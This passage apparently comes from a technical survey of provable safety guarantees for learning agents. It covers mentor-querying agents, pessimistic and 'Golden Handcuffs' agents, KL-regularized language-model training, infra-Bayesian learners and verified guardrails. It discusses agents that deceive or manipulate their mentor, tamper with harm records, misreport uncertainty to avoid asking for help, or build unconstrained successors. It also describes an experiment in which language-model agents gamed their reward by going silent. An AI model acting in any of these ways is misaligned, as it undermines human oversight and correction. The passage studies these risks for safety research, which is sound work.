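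Suppose the porter has driven straight on at a slope of 2 degrees and taken a detour at 9 degrees. The robot can then drive straight on at 2.01 degrees without asking. If the default learner proposes driving straight on at 8.99 degrees, the robot asks, because its only nearby record is of a detour.

The default learner can use exponential weights, with possible policies of the mentor as its list of methods.

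### The total risk of catastrophe

The probability of surviving T steps is the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so a small average risk is not enough to make survival likely. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds a risk of 1/√T at every step. The average risk goes to zero as T grows, so the agent meets the usual standard of sublinear regret. But over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step and the chance of survival is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If the added risk were T^(−3/2) per step, the total risk over the same run would be only about 1%.

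The total risk never decreases during a run. But a longer run can have a lower total risk than a shorter one, because the agent chooses ρ based on the planned length. When it plans a longer run, it applies a stricter standard of familiarity from the first step.

### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof consists of three reductions. A reduction turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another and limits how much worse the second solution can be.

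**Learning from fewer answers.** Suppose the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with VC dimension d, and the environment does not concentrate its states too heavily in a small region. Some learner that sees the mentor's action after every step then makes only about d log T wrong predictions in T steps. If the agent asks at only k random steps, it learns more slowly and makes about (T/k) × d log k wrong predictions.

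**Making each mistake cheap.** The agent now adds the check for familiarity. When it acts alone and differs from the mentor, it is still copying something the mentor did within distance ρ. By local generalization, this adds a risk of at most Lρ, so

total added risk ≤ Lρ × (number of wrong predictions).

In return, the agent has to ask more questions. The number is at most about 1/ρⁿ, multiplied by factors that depend on the number of actions and the size of the region the agent visits.

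**Getting from safety to reward.** Avoiding catastrophe in one building does not ensure high reward, since the robot could stay at its charging station. But this agent never observes μ, so it behaves the same way whatever μ is. The bound on added risk therefore holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, including one that represents the chance of reaching some desirable set of states. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the agent is nearly as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states at any given time. If the total added risk is at most R, these probabilities differ by at most R. Compared with the mentor, the agent then loses at most TR in reward over T steps because of differences in which states it reaches, and at most another R because of its choices within those states. Its regret is at most (T + 1)R, which is sublinear if R goes to zero as T grows.

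This last argument assumes that the next-state probabilities also satisfy local generalization. Regret is measured against a mentor that starts in the same state and acts alone throughout. If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. A trapped agent can therefore have high regret even if it is asymptotically optimal.

### The cost of asking

Plaut and colleagues set ρ to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a question, the total added risk and the average loss of reward per step are then all at most about

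T^(−1/(2n+2)).

In a run of 100 million steps in one dimension, the agent asks roughly 1 million questions, or 1% of steps. Its default learner makes about 100 wrong predictions, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total added risk is at most about 0.01. In ten dimensions, the agent asks roughly 43 million questions, or 43% of steps, and the factor for added risk is also 0.43.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, and added-risk factor, for 10⁸ steps | Steps needed to bring both down to 0.01 |
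|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.22 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.43 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 0.91 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

If each answer takes ten seconds, a million questions would occupy one person for about 1.4 working years, and 43 million would take about 60. The full bound on risk is also larger than the factor in the table, because it multiplies that factor by L and by roughly d log T, and log T alone is 18 here.

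An agent can lower its risk by asking for help more often. In one dimension, the earlier algorithm by Plaut and colleagues has a smaller risk factor, about 0.002, but asks for help at about 5% of steps.

The figures get worse so quickly because the number of cells needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Ten intervals of length 0.1 cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes ten billion cells of that width. In a high-dimensional space, almost every new state is therefore far from all the earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent even though it assumes that every mistake is recoverable, so irreversible mistakes are not the cause.

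A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so applying the theorem directly to images would be pointless. The theorem can be useful only if a few features determine what is safe and the agent measures similarity by those features. Someone has to tell the agent which features matter, or it has to learn them from earlier data. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent an initial set of examples, so that it does not have to cover the whole input space with questions.

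### Why the agent needs both assumptions

Without local generalization, a mentor is not enough to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove this for states that are random points on a line, with a mentor who takes one action inside a certain interval and another everywhere else. Such policies are easy to learn in the usual sense, because their VC dimension is only 2.

Suppose a corridor has a million equal sections. The mentor brakes in one of them and drives on in all the others, and any departure from what the mentor would do is fatal. A robot appears at a random point in the corridor at each of 100 million steps, and asks 10,000 questions. It can check at most 1% of the sections, so it has at most about a 1% chance of finding the one where the mentor brakes. It will land in that section about 100 times, and will crash if it drives on. Braking on a guess in a section it has not asked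 about would almost certainly be fatal too, because the mentor brakes in only one. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

Local generalization is not enough either if the mentor's policy could be anything. Suppose that in each of the million sections one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 4 million, and that the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in any other. With 10,000 questions, the robot has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. It guesses wrong on about 50 million steps, and although each wrong guess adds very little risk, its chance of surviving them all is about 4 in a million.

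The agent must also recognise unfamiliar states reliably. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can compute distances exactly, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. If a sharp change in risk separates two states that look alike, a good description would place them far apart. The agent must be able to measure how far the present state is from the nearest suitable record, but it does not need access to that description or the value of L.

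Experiments suggest that deciding when to ask for help is difficult even in a simple video game. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, where a character has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then compared rules for handing control to a mentor. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the best rules asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the mentor was more likely to take over in longer levels. Plaut adds that this worked only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

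### Fallible mentors

The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance may be slightly more than 5%. If the mentor is almost certain to cause one eventually, the long-run guarantee is worthless. In their earlier paper, they argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that even with a poor mentor, the bounds limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

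Delegative reinforcement learning is more fragile in this respect because its safety check tests only whether the mentor would ever take an action, however rarely. If the porter steers into the stairwell once in a million trips, the action passes the check. If the robot has sampled a hypothesis under which the stairwell is a short cut, it might take that action every time. The condition that the mentor never enters a trap rules out this case, but no human meets it exactly.

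In comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a forum post, Kosoy suggests ways to relax the conditions. One is to keep the agent's behaviour statistically close to the mentor's. If the mentor loses long-term value only slowly, an agent that stays close enough will also lose it slowly. Another is to judge the mentor's actions by the mentor's own beliefs about the world. The agent would then do as well as possible according to those beliefs, so the mentor would have good reason to build it. This is a weaker guarantee, because the mentor's beliefs may be wrong.

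### Manipulation and the willingness to ask

An agent could also make its mentor unreliable, for example by deceiving the mentor or tampering with the advice channel. Kosoy calls the resulting situations "corrupt states" and treats them like traps. The mentor must never enter one when acting alone, and the agent avoids them by taking only actions that the mentor might take. This defence is reasonable if manipulation requires an action the mentor would never take, but it fails if ordinary actions can add up to manipulation without the mentor noticing.

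In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor chooses actions by a fixed rule based on the state. Asking a question changes only what the agent knows, so the theorem does not cover an agent whose questions tire or mislead the mentor. The mentor also answers at once. If a real mentor took longer, a delivery robot could wait, but a self-driving car on a motorway often couldn't.

The theorems also assume that the agent follows the algorithm. Plaut grants that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the method as part of training, when an agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to ask, and not as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. The guarantee therefore depends on the success of training, which the theorems don't address.

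Supervision may also become too expensive when there are many agents per person. Plaut notes that handing it to another AI system does not solve the problem, because that system may also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. He argues that, at least in high-stakes areas, nobody should deploy agents that people can't supervise even partly, but he expects commercial pressure to do so anyway.

### Mentors weaker than the agent

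An agent that only imitates its mentor is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent never uses observed rewards, so if its mentor is a porter who always takes the ramp, it cannot discover that the lift is faster.

Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor because the mentor only has to take the best action with probability above ε at each step. Suppose the best plan has 20 steps, and the mentor would take the right action at each one with probability 0.1. The mentor would complete the whole plan only about once in 10²⁰ attempts, but the agent can still learn it. The guarantee no longer applies if the plan includes even one step that the mentor would never take.

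The original conditions also exclude dangers that the mentor can't prevent. If a disaster could happen at any moment, every delay lowers long-term value, so a mentor who satisfies the conditions must already be taking the best possible action to stop it. Kosoy wanted a guarantee for cases such as an AI that must block a dangerous AI that its human advisor can't. She proved a version with dangerous states, in which the mentor may lose long-term value with a small probability δ per step. Once the danger is over, the mentor must again avoid any irreversible loss.

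Suppose gas is leaking in a building and may explode at any step with probability δ. A code of n binary digits shuts off the gas, but confirming a wrong code causes an explosion. The mentor can recognise the correct code when it is on the display, but otherwise types at random, so finding it would take on the order of 2ⁿ steps. The robot has a short list of candidate codes. It can type one in n steps and then let the mentor decide whether to confirm it. If δ is n⁻⁵ and 1 − γ is n⁻⁶, the mentor alone is almost certain to fail when n is large, while the robot's chance of failure is at most a constant times n^(−1/4). This bound falls slowly, and with 10,000 digits it is still 0.1 times the constant.

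The robot succeeds by combining its short list with the mentor's ability to recognise the right answer. The mentor must still be willing to take each step of the solution with probability above ε. If the mentor would always reject a solution because it looks dangerous or makes no sense to a human, the robot cannot use it.

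## Safety guarantees from assuming the worst about the unfamiliar

An agent that asks for help has to recognise when it needs help. The agents in the previous section do this with a separate check before each action. Designers can instead build caution into the agent's planning, so that it assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar and either avoids it or hands over control. They then don't have to list the dangers, and the agent doesn't have to see the same state twice.

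### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent of this kind. Like AIXI, it is a Bayesian agent, and its class of environments includes the true one. AIXI averages over all the environments in its class, whereas this agent considers only a subset. It adds environments to the subset in order of weight, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the subset.

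Suppose the delivery robot considers four possible buildings, with weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The ramp's value is 0.6 in all of them, while the lift's values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. An ordinary Bayesian robot takes the lift, because the lift's weighted average value is about 0.79. A robot with β = 0.85 considers only the first two buildings and also takes the lift. A robot with β = 0.95 also considers the third building, where the lift's value is only 0.1, so it takes the ramp.

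Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also has a mentor. At each step, the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

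Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Their safety result is about any event E that has never happened before, as long as the environments in the class are complex enough to detect it:

probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E).

The environment μ_E is identical to the true environment μ until E happens, after which it always gives a reward of 0. No observation before E can distinguish them. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E will probably always be among the environments that the agent considers. Then any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or calls the mentor.

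The environment μ_E resembles the punishing environment in the dogmatic prior, which kept AIXI in a bad habit by making every departure from it look fatal. The same approach is useful here because the mentor can still introduce new actions. The guarantee also covers disasters the designers never thought of, but it requires extreme pessimism. If μ_E has a weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% risk, β must be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps by raising the weight of the true environment.

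Another example from Cohen and Hutter shows a gap in the guarantee. A mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 1/2. However large β is, the agent will choose the better action more than half the time in the long run. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor always chose. When β is close to 1, the safety theorem still holds, so the mentor probably takes the final step that convinces the observer. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent preparing an unprecedented event that the mentor then completes.

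Cohen and Hutter also give no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor, and the agent is practical to compute only for very simple classes of environments.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from an ordinary Bayesian agent by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments that can give a reward of −L, for a large L. An agent used to rewards near 1 therefore has little to gain from a change and believes it could lose a lot.

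Suppose the ramp earns 0.7 per trip and L is 1,000. The robot assigns a 99.9% probability to an untried lift earning 1 forever and a 0.1% probability to it earning −1,000 forever. The lift's expected value is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the robot stays on the ramp.

The agent is AIXI with this wider range of rewards and one or more trusted mentors. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- If the agent expects a value of −1 or less from even its best policy, a mentor chooses the next action.
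- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from it.

Around step one million with γ = 0.9, the random takeovers last about 23 steps and take up about 19% of the time. Around step one billion, they take up about 3%.

The performance theorem limits how far the agent falls behind its best mentor. Let gap(t) be the amount by which its value at step t is below the best mentor's, or 0 if it is ahead. For mentors that the agent picks with probability at least ε,

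expected total of gap(t)² over T steps ≤ 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3) + (4(L + 2)²/ε²) T^(2/3) ln(1/w(μ)) + smaller terms,

where the smaller terms grow no faster than T^(2/3) ln T. The average squared gap therefore goes to zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret. But the gap compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's present position, as in asymptotic optimality, so an agent that is already in a trap has no gap at all. Avoiding traps is the job of the safety theorem. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether E has just happened. There is a constant C such that if

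L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimising policy, meaning the part of the agent that maximises expected reward, never causes E before a mentor has done so. This is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's result because it holds with certainty, and the required L doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

### Measuring novelty by program length

The safety proof measures how novel a moment is by its *stopping complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the robot's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment. When the robot first enters the basement, the program "halt at the first entry to the basement" works, so the stopping complexity is low and the moment counts as novel. At the 500th entry, the program also has to contain the number 500, which takes at least 9 more bits. In the middle of a routine trip, the shortest program may be "halt at step 739,182".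 Oddly, a step with a simple number, such as step one billion, counts as novel even if nothing unusual happens.

Under the universal prior, the agent expects little from novel moments:

1. Take a program of q bits that halts now. For every environment that fits the history, there is another that copies it until this program halts and pays −L forever afterwards.
2. Describing the second environment takes only q + c more bits, where c is a constant. The two have made the same predictions so far, so the environments that pay −L from now on still have at least 2^(−q−c) of the total weight.
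3. No policy can therefore have an expected value above 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−q−c).
4. If L + 1 is at least 2^(q+c+1), this is −1 or less, and a mentor takes over.

The same calculation applies to the moment just after a possible action. If the action would cause a simple event for the first time, the agent expects −1 or less from it. The optimising policy acts only when something better than this is available, so it never chooses that action.

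Events become less novel as the mentors repeat them. If L is 1,024 times the minimum for an event, the event must happen at least 37 times before the optimising policy can cause it.

### The price of a large L

The minimum L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, while the performance bound grows with the square of L. Like the regret bound for UCRL2, it is informative only once it falls below T, and the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3) does so only when

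T > 216(L + 1)⁶.

| Bits for the event and the constant, K(E) + C | Minimum L | Steps before this term falls below T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | about 1 million | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁹² |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁸² |

At a billion steps per second, 3 × 10³⁸ steps would take about 10²² years. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary text, and it has to cover the constant C as well as the event. A program that recognises from camera images that someone has fallen down the stairs would surely need thousands of bits. The second term of the bound is usually even larger than the first. With a single mentor, an L of 2²⁰ and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the two terms together exceed T until about step 3 × 10⁴³.

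Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the safety rule calls a mentor on at most (L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w(μ)) steps on average, even over an endless run. With the same numbers and γ = 0.9, that is about 730 million steps. So the agent might match its mentors long before step 10³⁸, but no theorem guarantees it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some value of L gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

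They also acknowledge several limits. Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable. Because it can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, the caution that stops it from causing a new kind of disaster may also stop it from achieving something that no mentor has achieved. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to show that they are safe. The mentors must also avoid disasters in situations that the optimising policy has created, which is the problem in the coin example.

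The agent might also build a successor that lacks the agent's constraints, and a mentor who takes over from the agent may be unable to stop that successor. The theorem rules this out if a short enough program can recognise when a successor is being built and no mentor has done anything the program would count as building one. But a mentor who writes and runs software may well have already done something that counts.

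### Staying close to a trusted predictor

Developers of language models often use a more practical kind of caution. They first train a network to predict human text. Then they train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/ρ(x)),

where π(x) and ρ(x) are the probabilities that the agent and the predictor give to a course of action x. If the predictor gives something probability 0, the agent must do so too, or the divergence is infinite. An agent that always does something to which the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10 nats.

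Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can be close to the predictor without being close to the people the predictor imitates. Suppose these people never press a certain button, but the predictor has too little data to rule this out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the predictor presses the button 1% of the time, so its divergence from the predictor is 0 but its divergence from the people is infinite.

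Their main theorem is about a Bayesian predictor that uses the universal prior and has learned from the actions of trusted people. Whenever some event E happens for the first time, there is a policy that from then on stays close to the predictor and earns nearly the highest possible reward, according to the predictor's beliefs about the world. Its total divergence from the predictor is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, E and one further number, plus a constant. The proof uses the familiar construction, which pairs every model of the people with another in which they behave the same way until E happens and then maximise the reward. Both models fit the data equally well, so the predictor has to give the second some weight. After a novel event, the uncertainty that makes a pessimistic agent cautious therefore lets this agent pursue reward almost without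 constraint.

The theorem holds no matter how safe the people are, and more training data hardly helps. As data accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. An agent based on this model played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. After each student's reply, another model rated how positive it sounded, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. The researchers limited the agent's divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. They trained three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

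The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher gave an empty reply, the student tended to do the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agents with 20 nats used much of their allowance to establish the silence in the first few replies, and continuing it used almost none. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit in more replies and collect more rewards. With 10 nats the silence was less complete. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's teaching to the trained agents' in 85% of cases with the 10-nat limit and 89% with the 20-nat limit.

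Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the original training conversations, the share that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the agents were further from the human data than from the predictor. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total limit also didn't make the silence less frequent, so a small average divergence per token is not much reassurance.

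The experiment supports one part of the theory, that reinforcement learning can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor fails to rule out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the best policies are usually simple. The resulting behaviour was unhelpful but harmless, and the experiment used only one model and one reward that was easy to exploit.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the people that still has substantial weight. If three such models give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the predictor gives it 0%. If the true model is among them, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. An agent within 10 nats of the predictor is therefore also within 10 nats of the people. The predictor's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability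 that the agent asks for help, which goes to zero over time. But the agent may sometimes have to wait for help, and it may never do much better than people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the predictor for large models.

### Missing probability in the universal prior

The universal prior also leaves some probability unassigned, because some of its programs stop producing observations and no algorithm can find and remove all of them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares two interpretations of this missing probability. The first treats it as the chance that the agent dies and receives no more rewards. The second treats it as complete ignorance about what comes next, so the prior represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. A pessimistic agent then judges each policy by the worst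 distribution in the set.

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst possible continuation earns 0 forever, just as death does. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In one example, a safe action earns 1 and a risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes the risky action there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), and the lowest possible reward is 1. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. Always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3 if a stop means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance, because the worst continuation still earns 1 per step. How cautious the agent is depends on the worst outcome it considers, which is why Ebtekar and Cohen add −L to the possible outcomes.

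Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter prove that, under the ignorance interpretation, a program can approximate the value from below for a wide range of goals. This is not always possible if a stop is interpreted as death. But they give no bound on performance or harm, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs assume that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class. This is plausible for agents that use the universal prior, but nobody can compute those agents. A real agent is much simpler than the world, which may contain other agents as complex as it is. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of two players who each try to learn the other's strategy from a known class. A learning strategy that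 does well against every member of the class may not be in the class. If one player uses it, the other faces an opponent outside its hypothesis class.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for every action, and the agent judges an action by the worst distribution in its set. The robot's hypothesis might be that a parcel arrives on time with a probability of at least 0.6 if sent by the ramp and at least 0.3 if sent by the lift, whatever the people in the building do, so the robot doesn't have to predict their behaviour.

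Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove regret bounds for learners of this kind. The environment can choose any distribution from the set at each step, even with the aim of thwarting the agent. If M is a true hypothesis and M(a) is its set for action a, then

regret = T × max over a of (min over P in M(a) of the expected reward) − expected total reward.

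The benchmark is the highest reward that someone who knew M could guarantee. For the robot, this is 0.6 per trip, so it can have no regret even if the lift works 90% of the time and it never finds this out. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and the bound applies to each. If the class also includes the true hypothesis that the ramp works at least 75% of the time, the robot must eventually average about 0.75 or more per trip.

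The general algorithm makes predictions by running a kind of betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that gains wealth when the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. Another bettor gains wealth when the market predicts too much reward. Without it, the market could forecast 0.9 when the true figure is 0.8, because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis "at least 0.75".

For tasks split into separate episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of about H√(S³AT) after T episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret falls to 0.1 per episode after 40 million episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm with √T regret, up to logarithms, for a special case in which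 rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations between actions and average outcomes. They also proved that several small extensions of this case are NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out an efficient general algorithm for them.

These bounds remain valid in the Heaven or Hell problem, but only because the benchmark falls to zero. After a wrong first step, every action earns 0 forever, so a true hypothesis must include a reward of 0 for every action. The best guaranteed reward is then 0, so a robot that enters hell has no regret. Dividing the task into episodes helps only if each episode starts afresh.

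*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was more likely to give a reward of 1, but always planned for the worse of the safe and risky possibilities.

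When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time, so its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

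## Safety proofs against an explicit model of the world

A pessimistic agent's assumptions about the world are in its prior. Developers can instead write the assumptions down separately, where other people can inspect them, and prove that the system is safe if the assumptions are true. Engineers already do this for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful AI should do the same.

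Dalrymple and colleagues' main reason is that tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also cite bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### The world model, the specification and the verifier

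A "guaranteed safe" system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of the world model
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check statements about an agent's inputs and outputs. It could prove that a delivery robot never sends its motors a command above 2 metres per second, but not that the robot never falls down the stairs.

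Each component can be stronger or weaker. A world model might be a learned simulator that nobody understands, a causal model that experts have audited, or a simplification proven to follow from the laws of physics. A specification might cover one hazard or, at the extreme, everything people want. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough. Verifiers at the lowest of these three levels can calculate how much of the system's behaviour they have not checked, and those at the highest give a proof short enough for people to read.

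The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each action before the system carries it out.

### A verified robot that falls down the stairs

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a corridor towards a staircase at 2 metres per second. The specification is that it never reaches the edge. According to the world model, the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2b) = 4/4 = 1 metre to stop. A neural network steers the robot, but a simple controller measures the distance to the edge ten times a second and brakes fully as soon as the distance is 1.3 metres or less.

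The proof takes three steps:

1. At the last check before braking, the robot is more than 1.3 metres from the edge.
2. It travels 0.2 metres before the next check, so it starts braking more than 1.1 metres from the edge.
3. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it stops more than 0.1 metres from the edge.

The proof covers every starting point more than 1.3 metres away and every decision the neural network could make at that speed. But it may not hold on a wet floor, where stopping could take a longer distance.

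| Actual braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 m | always stops in time |
| 1.7 | 1.18 m | sometimes falls, depending on when the checks happen |
| 1.5 | 1.33 m | falls every time |

The proof contains no error, but one number in the world model is 25% too low, so a robot that never falls in the model always falls in reality.

The designers could make the model more conservative by allowing for any braking strength between 1 and 2. The controller would then have to start braking 2.3 metres from the stairs, and the proof would cover the wet floor but not ice, where braking strength might be only 0.5. The robot also could not enter any room within about 2 metres of the stairs unless it slowed down earlier.

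### Bounding the probability of harm

People may not know enough to write down a single world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start instead with a list of possible theories of the world, each with a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail, a check that can block actions, needs an upper limit on the harm probability under the true theory, even though nobody knows which theory is true.

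If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. From then on, the harm probability under the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability is an upper bound on the harm probability under the true theory. This is because the true theory's product can't be higher and its weight is at least as large. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed before the true theory has the largest weight.

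An agent's observations are rarely independent, so the more useful result drops that assumption:

1. By Bayes' rule, 1 divided by the true theory's current weight equals 1 divided by its prior weight, times the ratio (average probability of the data under all theories) / (probability under the true theory).
2. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this ratio never rises from one step to the next.
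3. A positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. Otherwise, a gambler could profit on average by buying it and waiting for the rise.
4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The guardrail can therefore leave out theories with very little weight. It ranks the theories by weight and lists each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at all times. The highest probability of harm under any listed theory is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

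Suppose the robot wants to use an old freight lift, and three theories about the lift started with equal weight:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| worn | 9% | 2% |
| failing | 1% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 0.77%, so a guardrail that blocks average risks above 1% would let the robot into the lift. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033. All three theories then stay on the list and the upper limit on the probability of harm is 50%, so a guardrail that uses this limit keeps the robot out. With α = 0.05, the failing-lift theory drops off the list and the limit falls to 2%, but the confidence falls to just under 85%.

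Like other Bayesian guarantees, the bound requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. But if that weight is very small, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a theory that takes 100 bits to describe, α has to be so small that the list will probably include some theory under which almost any action is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. One theory predicts harm itself and another predicts recorded harm, and their predictions match until the recording fails. If α is small enough, both theories probably stay on the list until then. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, even though the agent has never seen one.

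### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average reward of each arm depended on a hidden string of ten 0s and 1s, and the agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 strings. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. This made high rewards dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

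With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. In between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. For the theorem's guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000, which is so low that the agent can do very little.

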